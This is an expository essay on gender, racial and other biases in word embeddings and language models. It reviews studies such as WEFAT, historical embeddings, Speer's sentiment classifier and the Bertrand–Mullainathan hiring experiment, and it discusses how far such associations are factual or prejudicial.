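Comparing embeddings is sometimes enough to show that at least one doesn't match the facts. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) found that popular models agreed on the gender associated with some jobs, such as nurse (female) and CEO (male), but differed on others in both the direction and the strength of the association. If two models associate the same job with opposite genders, they can't both match the workforce, though each may accurately reflect its own training text.

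### The factual association test

To compare vectors with official statistics, Caliskan and colleagues devised the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, or WEFAT. It uses one list of target words instead of WEAT's two, and gives each word the score

s(w, A, B) = [mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)] / std cos(w, x),

where a runs over eight female words, b over eight male words, and x over all sixteen. A linear regression then shows how well the scores predict p(w).

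For 50 occupations, the GloVe scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in 2015 data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For 50 androgynous first names, such as Kelly, Taylor and Jesse, the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census was 0.84. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that the correlation for names was a little lower because the census data were old.

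In their draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues shortened occupation titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" because GloVe had no vectors for phrases, and they dropped titles they could not shorten this way. For names, they took the most popular ones in each tenth of the range from all male to all female, which makes a harder test than distinguishing clearly gendered names like Mary and John. They then removed the 20% of names whose vectors were least typical of names, because a word like "Will" has other uses. The results do not seem specific to GloVe, since Word2vec vectors trained on Google News also gave significant results, and the two embeddings' gender scores for occupations correlated at 0.88.

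In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) compared the gender associations of 62 occupations in GloVe vectors, trained on Wikipedia and newswire text, with UK employment statistics. They found a weaker correlation of 0.57. They also used different gender words, a different score and different jobs, so the country is only one possible reason for the difference.

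### Why a high correlation does not give the right percentages

Correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and it equals 1 if they fall exactly on any rising line. Suppose women hold 10%, 50% and 90% of the jobs in three occupations, and a program estimates 40%, 50% and 60%. The correlation is 1, even though two of the three estimates are off by 30 percentage points.

WEFAT scores run from −2 to 2, and converting them to percentages requires a regression line fitted to the labor statistics. The vectors alone therefore can't predict the percentage of women in an occupation, although the researchers wrote, in a passage quoted by the linguistics blog Language Log, that they could predict it accurately "using nothing but the semantic closeness" of the occupation's name to feminine words.

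With a correlation of 0.90, the scores account for 81% of the variance in the percentages, and even the best-fitting line leaves errors with a standard deviation about 44% as large as that of the percentages. If the percentages had a standard deviation of 30 points, a typical error would be around 13 points.

Dividing by the spread of a word's own cosines also limits what the score can measure. It caps the score at 2, for the same reason that WEAT's effect size cannot exceed 2. In the toy vocabulary, where "she" and "he" are the only gender words, nurse and receptionist both score exactly 2, although nurse has the larger gap between its two cosines. With longer lists, the score reflects how consistently a job is closer to one list than to the other, so a job where women hold 70% of the posts could score as high as one where they hold 95%.

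A system can correctly reflect which gender is more common in an occupation but still get the percentage badly wrong. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), for example, all six image generators produced only women when asked for nurses.

### A century of American text

Garg and colleagues asked whether the match between embeddings and the workforce also holds for the past. Their score for a word w is

‖w − v(men)‖ − ‖w − v(women)‖,

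where v(men) is the average vector of a list of male words and v(women) the average for the female ones. It is positive when the word lies closer to the female average. They compared these scores with the percentage of women in each occupation minus the percentage of men.

The first comparison was between the gender scores of occupations in the Google News vectors and the proportions of men and women in those occupations in 2015. The workforce figures accounted for about half of the variance in the scores (r² = 0.499, a correlation of about 0.71). Occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women had scores close to zero.

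The historical analysis used nine embeddings, one for each decade from 1910 to 1990, trained on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. The scores correlated with census figures in every decade, although r² was only 0.123 in the weakest. A single regression line for all the decades fitted nearly as well as a model with an adjustment for each one (r² of 0.236 against 0.298), so a given score corresponds to roughly the same share of women in any decade. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved towards zero as women entered more of these occupations.

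In every decade, however, even occupations with as many women as men lay closer to the male words. A historian can therefore use these vectors to follow a trend, but a score of zero does not mean equal numbers of women and men.

The evidence is weaker for ethnic groups. Garg and colleagues used surnames to represent each group and found that associations in the embeddings correlated with Hispanic workers' shares of occupations with an r² of 0.279, but with Asian workers' shares with an r² of only 0.065. They left out Black Americans because the surnames common among Black and white Americans overlap too much.

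The vectors also reflected more than the makeup of the workforce. Crowd workers' ratings of how strongly people stereotype each occupation as male or female fitted the Google News scores better than women's actual share of each occupation did (r² of 0.655 against 0.452). Where the embedding associated an occupation more strongly with women than its share of women would predict, the crowd workers also tended to rate it as more female than that share would predict. The correlation between the two sets of prediction errors was 0.811.

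In a draft under the same title, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) put the ratings and the workforce shares into one regression. The ratings still predicted the embedding scores, but the shares no longer did so significantly. Perhaps the vectors match the workforce largely because people's beliefs about jobs do. The regression can't prove this, because single words match census categories only roughly, and a noisy measure tends to show a weaker effect when a cleaner one is in the same regression. But the result is a reason not to treat "descriptive" and "stereotypical" as alternatives, since an association can match employment figures and still get its strength from a stereotype.

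### Countries and states

Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, compared places instead of decades. They collected English-language tweets from 100 days in 2018 and trained a separate word2vec embedding for each of 99 countries and 51 American regions (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.). For a themed list of words W, such as words about government, they calculated

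mean over w in W of w · (f − m) / ‖f − m‖,

where f and m are the average vectors of the female and male words. This is the list's average position along a gender direction. They then compared the results with 18 international statistics on gaps between men and women, and with five American ones.

In countries where government words were more female-associated, women tended to have more political power, with an R² of 0.28 for a political empowerment index and 0.25 for women's share of ministerial posts. For workplace words, the R² with women's share of professional and technical jobs was 0.27. Within the United States, stronger female associations with science, technology and mathematics words went with a higher share of women among math and computer science graduates (R² of 0.28).

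The strongest American result, with an R² of 0.51, is harder to interpret. In states where tweets associated words such as "dangerous" and "toxic" more strongly with women, women earned less relative to men. Friedman and colleagues call this consistent with the hypothesis that men in some cultures assert dominance when they feel their masculinity is under threat. Whatever the explanation, the association is evidence of a pay gap, but "women are dangerous" does not accurately describe the states where that gap is wide.

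The international comparison paired nine word lists with 18 statistics, and some of the 162 pairs would look strongly related by chance. Four lists of random words served as a check, and none had an R² above 0.09 with any of the statistics, so chance is unlikely to explain all the stronger results. The method slightly inflates the results for the themed lists, because the researchers used a fifth of the countries to select the most predictive words and then included those countries in the final calculation. Word frequency could also have affected the results, as it did when van Loon and colleagues compared American cities.

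*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied WEAT to word vectors for dozens of languages, trained on Wikipedia and web text, and found stronger gender stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. So we shouldn't expect stereotypes in text to be stronger wherever women are worse off. The study measured links such as career with men and family with women, which need not vary in the same way as the position of government words.

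### What social scientists would lose

Sutton and colleagues measured the loss directly by removing the gender direction from their vectors and repeating the comparison with UK employment statistics. The correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.178 and was no longer statistically significant, so someone with only the altered vectors could not have discovered which jobs British women do.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the example of a researcher who needs gender associations to infer from historical job advertisements whether more men or women worked in certain roles. *Sexist textbooks*, which analyzes 1,255 books from 34 countries, uses embeddings as one measure of how teaching materials portray men and women. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes how Kurdi and colleagues tested the psychological theory that groups people consider warm are not generally the ones they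 consider competent. In an embedding based on 600 billion words of online text, however, the two qualities went together.

Much of this research relies on associations that are false of the people they describe. In the vectors for 1910, the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames, compared with white ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "passive" and "sensitive". These words reflect how Americans wrote about Asians, and surveys offer some evidence that such associations track stereotypes. Psychologists asked Princeton students about their stereotypes of Chinese people in 1933, 1951 and 1969. Garg and colleagues found that changes in the students' answers between the first and last surveys accounted for nearly half of the variance in the changes in the embeddings (r² = 0.472). Nobody can now survey the Americans of 1910, so their writing is some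 of the best evidence left of their stereotypes.

Erasing associations would therefore deprive social scientists of evidence about attitudes as well as employment, but only if they had no access to the original vectors or text. A company can alter the embeddings in its hiring software without affecting a historian who uses another copy.

### What writers leave out

People do not write about things in proportion to how often they happen. They rarely mention that people breathe, while murders get far more attention than their number would suggest. This is called reporting bias, and *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, by Gordon and Van Durme, discusses the problems it causes for programs that try to learn facts from text.

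The phrase "male nurse" appears more often in text than "female nurse", and Bolukbasi and colleagues add that "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback". A program that relied on such phrases would therefore rate nursing as a more masculine job than playing quarterback. Counting whole sentences can also mislead. *Sexist textbooks* points out that "he went to the doctor" contains a male word and an occupation but doesn't indicate the doctor's gender.

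Embeddings can partly overcome this because they draw on many other contexts. English pronouns probably help them capture facts about gender. Writers rarely need the word "female" to describe a nurse, but when they mention the nurse again they often have to choose between "she" and "he". Grammar doesn't require them to mention a person's ethnicity or religion, so there is less reason to expect embeddings to recover facts about those. The low figure for Asian workers fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

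Reporting bias can also affect which members of an occupation appear in print. If an occupation had equal numbers of men and women in the 1930s, but books from that decade mostly described the men, the occupation's name would end up closer to the male words. The vectors would then reflect the books accurately but not the workforce. This may be why the historical embeddings are skewed towards men.

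### Old texts and missing writers

An accurate association can go out of date. If women's share of an occupation rises from 20% to 50% over thirty years, vectors trained on text from the whole period may not match the share at either the start or the end. Garg and colleagues acknowledge a mild form of this problem in their comparison of the Google News vectors, which were trained on several years of articles, with the workforce of 2015. Their separate embeddings for each decade avoid most of it. The vectors for 1910 are useful for studying 1910, but a program that used them to describe today's workers would be wrong about many jobs.

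Text also overrepresents people who write a lot, or whose writing is easy to collect. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say that web text doesn't represent any one population, and that their results suggest a disproportionately American one. Friedman and colleagues collected from 98,000 tweets for Mauritius to 122 million for the United Kingdom, of which they sampled 10 million. They used only English tweets. In a country where few people tweet in English, the embedding can reveal something about those few, and perhaps about foreign visitors, but much less about everyone else. When a group writes little of the text, the embedding's associations with that group mostly reflect what other people write about it.

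### Tracing an association to particular articles

Even a large collection can owe an association to a small part of it. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, developed a way to find the documents responsible. They define the contribution of a document p as

ΔB = B(w) − B(w̃),

where B is a measure such as WEAT's effect size, w is the embedding trained on all the text, and w̃ is the one trained on everything except p.

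Retraining the embedding for every document would take far too long, so Brunet and colleagues use an approximation that holds GloVe's context vectors and constants fixed. Each word's vector is then the solution to its own small fitting problem, and one calculation estimates how far the vector moves when a document's co-occurrences are removed from the counts. To check the method, they removed sets of documents and retrained the embedding. The predicted and actual changes agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.985.

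In New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, science words were more strongly associated with men than arts words were, with an effect size of 1.14. Removing a selected 0.07% of the articles reversed the result. With word2vec, removing 10,000 articles chosen the same way, less than 1% of the total, reduced the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11. Neither removal noticeably affected how well the vectors solved analogies.

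The articles that strengthened the association included obituaries of male scientists and a piece headlined "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", which listed almost only men. Those that weakened it included interviews with female doctors and scientists and a piece on the barriers facing women in astronomy. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms.

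An accurate list of new academy members can thus strengthen a stereotype as effectively as a prejudiced opinion piece. But the result also shows that WEAT scores are fragile. Many of the influential articles dealt with astronomy or contained the word "hers", because "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists and a few articles could shift their vectors far. The result therefore doesn't show that 0.07% of the newspaper caused its whole portrayal of women in science.

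### When better text would help

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, distinguish two problems that people often call "biased data". Representation bias arises when the data underrepresent part of the population a system will serve, so the system works less well for that part. Historical bias arises when the world itself conflicts with the values or aims a system should follow, and it can occur even with perfect data.

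ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, is an example of representation bias. About 45% of its images came from the United States, but only 1% came from China and 2.1% from India. A program trained on it was worse at recognizing a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. Even a sample that matches the population may contain too few examples of a group that makes up 5% of it.

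One can tell the two problems apart in an embedding by asking how better text would change it. If "surgeon" is associated with men because the text is decades old or comes almost entirely from a few countries, more suitable text should weaken the association. If most surgeons in the relevant population are men, the association may remain even with better text. Suresh and Guttag describe an engineer who improves a smile detector by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague tries the same remedy on a program that rates job candidates, but it fails because the human ratings in the additional data favor men just as the old ones did.

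An association can have both problems, for instance if most surgeons are men but old text exaggerates the majority. But if an association accurately describes the population a system serves, missing data is not a valid objection to it. In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show the same proportion, and argue that the people affected should have a say. Google had already changed its results to show more women.

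## Associations that express prejudice

A census can test the association between "nurse" and "woman" by counting how many nurses are women, but it can't test the association between "Jamal" and "unpleasant". A survey could measure how much people like the name, though the results would describe the people surveyed, not men called Jamal.

A prejudicial association demeans a social group or leads to unfair treatment of its members when a person or program acts on it. The association between "flowers" and "pleasant" expresses an evaluation that counting can't confirm, but it demeans nobody. An accurate association, such as the one between "nurse" and "woman", can still be prejudicial if acting on it leads to unfair treatment.

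Words like "criminal", "lazy" and "illegal" are harder to sort because they both describe conduct and condemn it. Someone might cite government crime statistics to defend the closeness of a group's names to "robbery" as descriptive, but they would have to show that the strength of the association tracks measured rates across groups. Reporting bias makes text a poor source for such rates.

### Names and pleasant words

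Caliskan and colleagues used WEAT to test GloVe vectors trained on web text for associations that psychologists had already found in people, including some about race, age and gender.

| Closer to the first attribute | Closer to the second attribute | Attributes | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American names (32) | African American names (32) | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 |
| European American names from a résumé experiment (16) | African American names from the same experiment (16) | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 |
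| The same 16 names | The same 16 names | a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.28 |
| Young people's names (8) | Old people's names (8) | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 |
| Male names (8) | Female names (8) | career, family | 1.81 |
| Mathematics words (8) | Arts words (8) | male, female | 1.06 |
| Science words (8) | Arts words (8) | male, female | 1.24 |

The associations for race and age are evaluations, while those for gender are partly factual, because one could count how many men and women have paid jobs, look after children or take degrees in mathematics. But the link between women and family is also a stereotype about what women want or ought to do, and WEAT cannot distinguish the stereotype from the fact. The effect size of 1.81 means that the male and female names separate almost cleanly, not that the gap between them is large.

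Gender associations of this kind persist in recent models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to two current embedding models, using 20 "agentic" (roughly, assertive and independent) and 20 "communal" (caring and cooperative) synthetic job postings. The agentic postings were closer to male words, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45.

Part of the 1.41 in the race results may reflect the rarity of African American names rather than hostile writing. These names are rarer in most text, and embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some of the names because they hardly occurred. Van Loon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wolfe and Caliskan in which the scores of minority names were highly correlated with their frequency.

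Something similar happens in language models. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models which of two first names fitted better into sentences about birthdays, taxes and the like. Popular names had an advantage in all five. In two of them it was clearly larger than the advantage of white names, in a third the two advantages were about equal, and the other two models leaned very slightly away from white names. (The order of the names mattered more than anything else. The models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second.)

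The reason for these associations matters a great deal to a social scientist who wants to infer attitudes from text. It matters less to someone named Lakisha, because a program that relied on these vectors would give her application a lower rating regardless.

### Callbacks for Emily and Lakisha

The 16 names in two of the race tests come from a field experiment on hiring. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to choose distinctively white and African American names, checked in a survey that people recognized them as such, and assigned them to the résumés at random.

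Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African American names. At those rates, a white applicant has to send about 10 résumés for one callback and a Black applicant about 15. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé also helped white applicants more. It raised their callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%, but raised the rate for African American names only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

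Random assignment means that the names caused the gap, but employers can infer more than race from a name. They might have taken "Lakisha" as a sign of a poor family. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between the callbacks for each name and the education of mothers who gave it to their children. Résumés with addresses in wealthier neighborhoods got more callbacks, but the increase was no larger for Black names than for white ones, which also counts against a class-based explanation. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that they measured callbacks and not job offers, and that many African Americans don't have such distinctive names.

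Caliskan and colleagues present their result as further evidence that implicit bias helps to explain the employers' behavior. The evidence is suggestive, since the names that did worse with employers are also closer to unpleasant words in web text, but it compares only two groups of names. A more demanding test would be whether, among the African American names, those closest to "unpleasant" also got the fewest callbacks. The employers were people reading faxed résumés in 2001 and 2002, so the experiment shows how this kind of prejudice can harm job applicants, but not that any embedding caused harm.

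Later experiments found discrimination in the same direction. Quillian, Pager and colleagues pooled American field experiments conducted since 1989 and found that white applicants received 36% more callbacks than African Americans on average, a gap that did not change over 25 years. Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023) reports that an analysis of 90 studies from six countries also found little change in discrimination since the 1990s, with few exceptions.

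*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) found a smaller gap in more than 83,000 applications sent to 108 of the largest American companies. Black names reduced an applicant's chance of being contacted by 2.1 percentage points, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. The gap was similar whichever outside firm ran a company's hiring website, so screening software probably doesn't explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

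### A racist classifier made from ordinary parts

An association can enter a system without anyone having thought about race. Robyn Speer, a developer of the knowledge graph ConceptNet, demonstrated this in 2017 with the tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. Some readers objected that no serious engineer works that way, and Speer responded a month later in ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*.

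The tutorial builds a sentiment classifier, a program that estimates whether a text is positive or negative. Companies use such programs to sort customer feedback, for instance. Speer made the most conventional choice at every step:

1. Download GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words of web text.
2. Download a standard list of positive and negative words. It contains no names or nationalities that could teach the program a prejudice directly.
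3. Train a simple classifier to predict from a word's vector whether the word is positive or negative, holding back a tenth of the list as a test. It got 95% of the test words right.
4. Give each word w the score log P(positive | w) − log P(negative | w), and average the scores of all the words in a sentence.

"This example is pretty cool" scored 3.89 and "meh, this example sucks" scored −1.18, as one would hope. Then Speer tried some neutral sentences.

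| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

Averaging word scores across a sentence makes the gap between names look smaller than it is. The sentences about Emily and Shaniqua differ by 2.70, but three of their four words are the same, so the scores of the names must differ by four times as much, about 10.8. That is more than half the distance between "totalitarian" (−10.9) and "low-cost" (9.2), the lowest and highest scores in a sample of test words.

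Speer had first noticed the problem with restaurant reviews, where a similar program ranked Mexican restaurants too low even though neither the star ratings nor the reviews justified it. This happened because "Mexican" often appears on the web with "illegal", in arguments about immigration. A restaurant that does something illegal deserves a bad score, and the program gave Mexican restaurants some of the same penalty.

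To measure the effect more systematically, Speer scored 153 names from four lists (white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim) and calculated an F-value, the ratio of the variation between the groups to the variation within them. The F-value was 13.0 with GloVe and 15.6 with word2vec vectors trained on Google News, so disreputable websites were not the only source of the bias. Training the classifier with 800 neutral words as a third category made little difference.

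With ConceptNet's own vectors, which Speer had altered to weaken ethnic and other prejudices, the F-value fell to 3.8 and accuracy on the test words rose to 97.5%. Speer concluded that "there is no trade-off", but the gain in accuracy probably came from better data. Those vectors were also built from a knowledge graph and several other sources, and Speer had reported a few months earlier that the alteration itself lowered scores on other tests of quality by about 1%. The comparison still shows that a classifier can judge sentiment well without rating Shaniqua so far below Emily.

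The follow-up post examined a real product, Perspective API, which an offshoot of Google offered to detect "toxic" comments. It rated "Hello, my name is Emily" 4% likely to be toxic and the same sentence with "Shaniqua" 21%. "Christianity is a major world religion" got 37%, and the same sentence about Islam got 66%. In April 2018 Speer corrected the post's claim that the product was built on word2vec. Perspective's developers blamed the scores for names on how it handled words missing from its vocabulary, which contained all the typical white names. They had also lowered the scores in their online demonstration, but Speer says they had not fundamentally changed the model.

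Newer systems behave differently, but not all in the same way. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 large language models short biographies that differed only in the person's name and asked yes-or-no questions about each person. Eighteen of the models called people with Black names aggressive more often, but the difference averaged only 1.2 percentage points and was statistically significant in just one model. Across all the traits, groups and models, 116 of 2,964 comparisons were significant. The agreement between models makes it unlikely that chance explains the whole pattern, but the models learn from similar text, so their results aren't 19 independent confirmations.

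On hiring, the bias ran in the opposite direction, with all 19 models rating people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names. The average difference was 3.1 points, and for Arab names it was 7.6 points. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected the kind of bias that auditors test for most often.

Dialect lowered the models' ratings much more. When Törnberg wrote the same content in African American Vernacular English instead of standard English, the share of "yes" answers fell by 77 points for professional tone, 31 points for hireability, and 18 points for intelligence. The drop for intelligence can't be defended as a report of convention, because the two versions made the same statements. One might defend the drop for professional tone that way, since "professional" English usually means standard English.

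### Allocative and representational harm

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished two kinds of harm in 2017. Allocative harm is the unfair distribution of something of value, such as a job interview or a place near the top of a restaurant ranking. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, even if there are no material consequences. A comment filter that deletes a post because it mentions Islam does allocative harm, since the writer loses the chance to be heard. If the filter labels an ordinary sentence about Islam "66% toxic", the label insults Muslims even if nobody deletes the sentence, which is a representational harm.

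Allocative harm is easier to establish than representational harm because one can count callbacks or rankings, but it requires a decision, and a file of vectors doesn't make decisions. Representational harm can occur when people see what programs produce from the vectors, including research output, even though hardly anyone reads the vectors themselves. An early draft of *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga et al., 2019) printed groups of first names above the offensive words that an embedding associated with them. Some colleagues were taken aback and pointed out that this could be especially hurtful to readers who found their own name at the top of a column. The final version puts the most offensive words in a table without the names.

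A stereotype can do either kind of harm while sounding like praise. In Törnberg's experiment, 17 of the 19 models more often rated people with Asian names as intelligent, and 15 as creative. But 18 rated them as less confident and less sociable, and 17 as weaker leaders. Similarly, American employers regard Asian Americans as good at technical work but pass them over for management, a pattern researchers call the "bamboo ceiling." A company that used such ratings to choose managers would reject Asian applicants partly because of a stereotype that many people regard as a compliment.

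A flattering association can harm people by itself too. A program that assumes one group is clever puts everyone else at a disadvantage and sets an expectation that individual members of the group may not meet. Flattering associations can also coexist with insulting ones that contradict them. The models more often rated people with Hispanic names as intelligent, yet 18 of 19 rated them as less likely to have a background in science or technology.

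A test of pleasantness can miss a prejudice. "Family" is a pleasant word, so an association between women and family would raise women's scores on such a test. That association could still keep a woman from getting an interview if an employer's program searched for words about careers.

### Which prejudices get looked for

WEAT can find only the associations that someone thought of testing. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020) reports a search in April 2019 that found 28 papers on bias in word embeddings. Of these, 26 mentioned gender and 15 mentioned race or ethnicity. About a tenth mentioned age or religion, and none mentioned political views or sexual orientation. Nineteen of the papers on gender described bias against women, and none considered possible bias against men.

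Swinger and colleagues tried to do without a list of suspected prejudices. Their program takes an embedding and a large collection of first names from American birth records. It sorts the names into 12 groups purely by the closeness of their vectors, and does the same with the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words, which it sorts into 64 categories such as food or occupations. Within each category it then looks for the three words w with the highest values of

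(X − μ) · (w − A),

where X is the average vector of one group of names, μ is the average over all the groups, and A is the average of the words in the category. A word scores highly if it differs from the rest of its category in the same direction as the group's names differ from other names.

A program that searches for the strongest associations will find some that look strong even in pure noise. To allow for this, Swinger and colleagues rotated all the word vectors at random while leaving the names in place, which destroys any real relationship between the words and the names. They then repeated the search. They did this 10,000 times and kept only the associations that scored higher than nearly all the rotated versions.

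The groups of names reflected race, gender and age, although the program was given no information about any of these. One group consisted largely of Israeli names, which an American researcher might not have thought to test. Of the 768 possible pairings of a name group with a word category, 235 were significant for word2vec, 160 for fastText (a similar tool from Facebook) and 442 for GloVe.

In word2vec, a group of names that included Miguel and Emilio was associated with "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported". A group that included Jamell and Demetrius was associated with "aggravated robbery". But Miguel's group was also associated with "tortillas" and "salsa", and the Israeli names with "hummus", and few people would want to correct those associations. People still have to decide which of the associations the program finds are prejudices.

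Swinger and colleagues asked crowd workers to match words to groups of names according to society's stereotypes, not their own opinions. Workers chose from about eight groups on average, and their most popular choice agreed with the program for 72% of the word2vec associations they judged, 80% for fastText and 48% for GloVe. The shares rated offensive were 35%, 38% and 24%. These figures cover only the 12 strongest categories for each embedding. Workers also earned a bonus for agreeing with one another, which may have pushed them towards the most familiar stereotypes.

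Deleting the names would not remove the associations. "Hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". A program comparing applicants with job descriptions could thus favor women or men based on their college sports. Swinger and colleagues checked 2,713 such combinations in word2vec, and 99% of them were consistent with the associations of the original name groups. The high rate is less surprising given that they built the combinations from words already associated with the same names, but it does mean that such associations can affect a decision in many ways other than through names.

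The method can also miss some groups of people. It found no sizable group of Asian American first names, though one appeared when the researchers used surnames. It may miss any group whose members don't have distinctive names, which would include most gay people, disabled people and political conservatives.

Rozado covered some of these groups using words that name them. For each comparison, such as liberals and conservatives, he subtracted one side's combined vectors from the other's to get a line in the embedding, similar to a gender direction. He then checked whether positive words lay towards one end. He tested seven widely used embeddings with 17 lists of positive and negative words. The main list had 3,623 entries, compared with 50 in WEAT's.

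Negative words were closer to working-class and middle-class people than to the rich, to older people than to the young, to Muslims than to Christians, and to conservatives than to liberals. As in earlier work, negative words were also closer to African American names than to white names, but the results for words such as "Hispanics" and "Asians" were mixed. In most comparisons between men and women, positive words were closer to women. Removing a quarter of the words that defined each group hardly changed the results.

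Rozado suggests that researchers overlooked bias against conservatives partly because universities lean left. He concedes that this does not explain why they also overlooked bias against Muslims. Alternatively, he says, later researchers may have followed the first papers, which happened to be about gender.

### Objections to treating them all alike

Rozado doubts that all of these results should be called "bias". Most people would rather be rich than poor, and old age brings illness and death closer, so some negative words would lie near "old" and "poor" even if every writer respected old and poor people. Lists of negative words also include both words for misfortune and words for fault. "Sufferer" and "uncompassionate" are both negative, but only the second is a criticism. An association between poor people and suffering may come from sympathetic reporting, and erasing it would not obviously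 help poor people.

That objection doesn't apply to the results for conservatives. When Rozado looked for the pairs of opposites that best matched the line from conservatives to liberals, the conservative end had words such as "intolerant", "stingy" and "unintelligent", which are criticisms of character. Political views, unlike first names, are opinions that people are entitled to think foolish, but criticizing a view is different from assuming that anyone who holds it is stingy. Religions also consist partly of opinions, and most people think it wrong to mark down a job applicant for being Muslim.

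As Kline and colleagues explain, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, sex, religion or national origin, and federal guidance adds age for people 40 and over, disability and genetic information. Neither includes class or political opinion. In the experiment at 108 large companies, applicants whose graduation dates implied an age over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the same experiment, reports no significant difference along political lines. So there is better evidence of unequal treatment for race, and to a lesser extent for age, than for politics, at least at the first stage of hiring for entry-level jobs. That is a reason to give race priority in hiring software, but a weak reason to ignore class, because a lower rating for a capable working-class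 applicant is unfair whether or not a statute forbids it.

Rozado also argues that concern about bias against women may be overstated, since embeddings associate women with positive words on the whole. He notes that "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer" are closer to male words, just as "programmer" is. These averages are a useful correction to papers that tested only prestigious jobs. But when a recruiter ranks applicants for a programming job, a woman who is placed lower because "programmer" is closer to male words isn't helped by the positive associations women have overall.

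The same reasoning applies to the association between conservatives and intolerance. This association would have little effect on software sorting résumés that don't mention politics, but a comment filter that used it could hide one side of a political argument more often than the other.

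## When a true generalization is still wrong to use

Most nurses are women, but a program that assumes a particular nurse is a woman may mistranslate a sentence or rank a man's application too low. To explain what can be wrong with such an assumption, Rudolph and colleagues classify generalizations about groups as false, true but fragile, or true and stable. A fragile generalization is one that would stop being true if society changed.

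About 85% of American nurses were women in 2017. A language model that used female pronouns for nurses 95% of the time would be inaccurate. A model that did so 85% of the time would match the workforce, but people might still object to the association, because the share of women is this high only for social reasons. Rudolph and colleagues use height as an example of a stable generalization, since they suppose that biology explains why men are about 7% taller than women on average.

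They think all three kinds can count as bias in Kelly's sense of a departure from a norm, though the norm differs from case to case. They don't claim that developers should remove every such association.

### From a generalization to an action

Rudolph and colleagues adapt a scheme from Gabbrielle Johnson that divides biased reasoning into four steps. In their example, Bob has an elderly colleague called Jan.

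1. Input: Jan is elderly.
2. Generalization: elderly people are generally bad with computers.
3. Conclusion: Jan is bad with computers.
4. Action: Bob tries to help Jan join a video call.

Johnson's scheme also includes a contrast group, such as young people, about whom Bob would not have reasoned this way.

A static embedding contributes the generalization. It stores this as distances between vectors, not as a statement such as "nurses are women", which is why *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) compares this kind of bias to implicit bias in people. The other steps depend on the system that uses the embedding. In the hypothetical university directory, where a search engine ranks John's page above Mary's, the input is the name on the page, the generalization is the closeness of computing terms to male names, the conclusion is the lower score for Mary's page, and the action is the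 ranking.

### Inaccurate generalizations

The argument against a false generalization assumes that the model's figure differs from the true one, that conclusions drawn from the model's figure will err in the same direction, and that the system ought to be accurate about the fact in question. Each of these assumptions can be false.

Some generalizations don't specify a proportion that can be checked. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, cites the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie's finding that adults reliably accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. People treat the property as typical of the whole kind because it is distinctive and dangerous. Antony sees the same pattern in white Americans' attitudes to Muslims since September 11, 2001. A cosine between word vectors doesn't specify a proportion either, so one has to spell out the generalization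 before calling it false.

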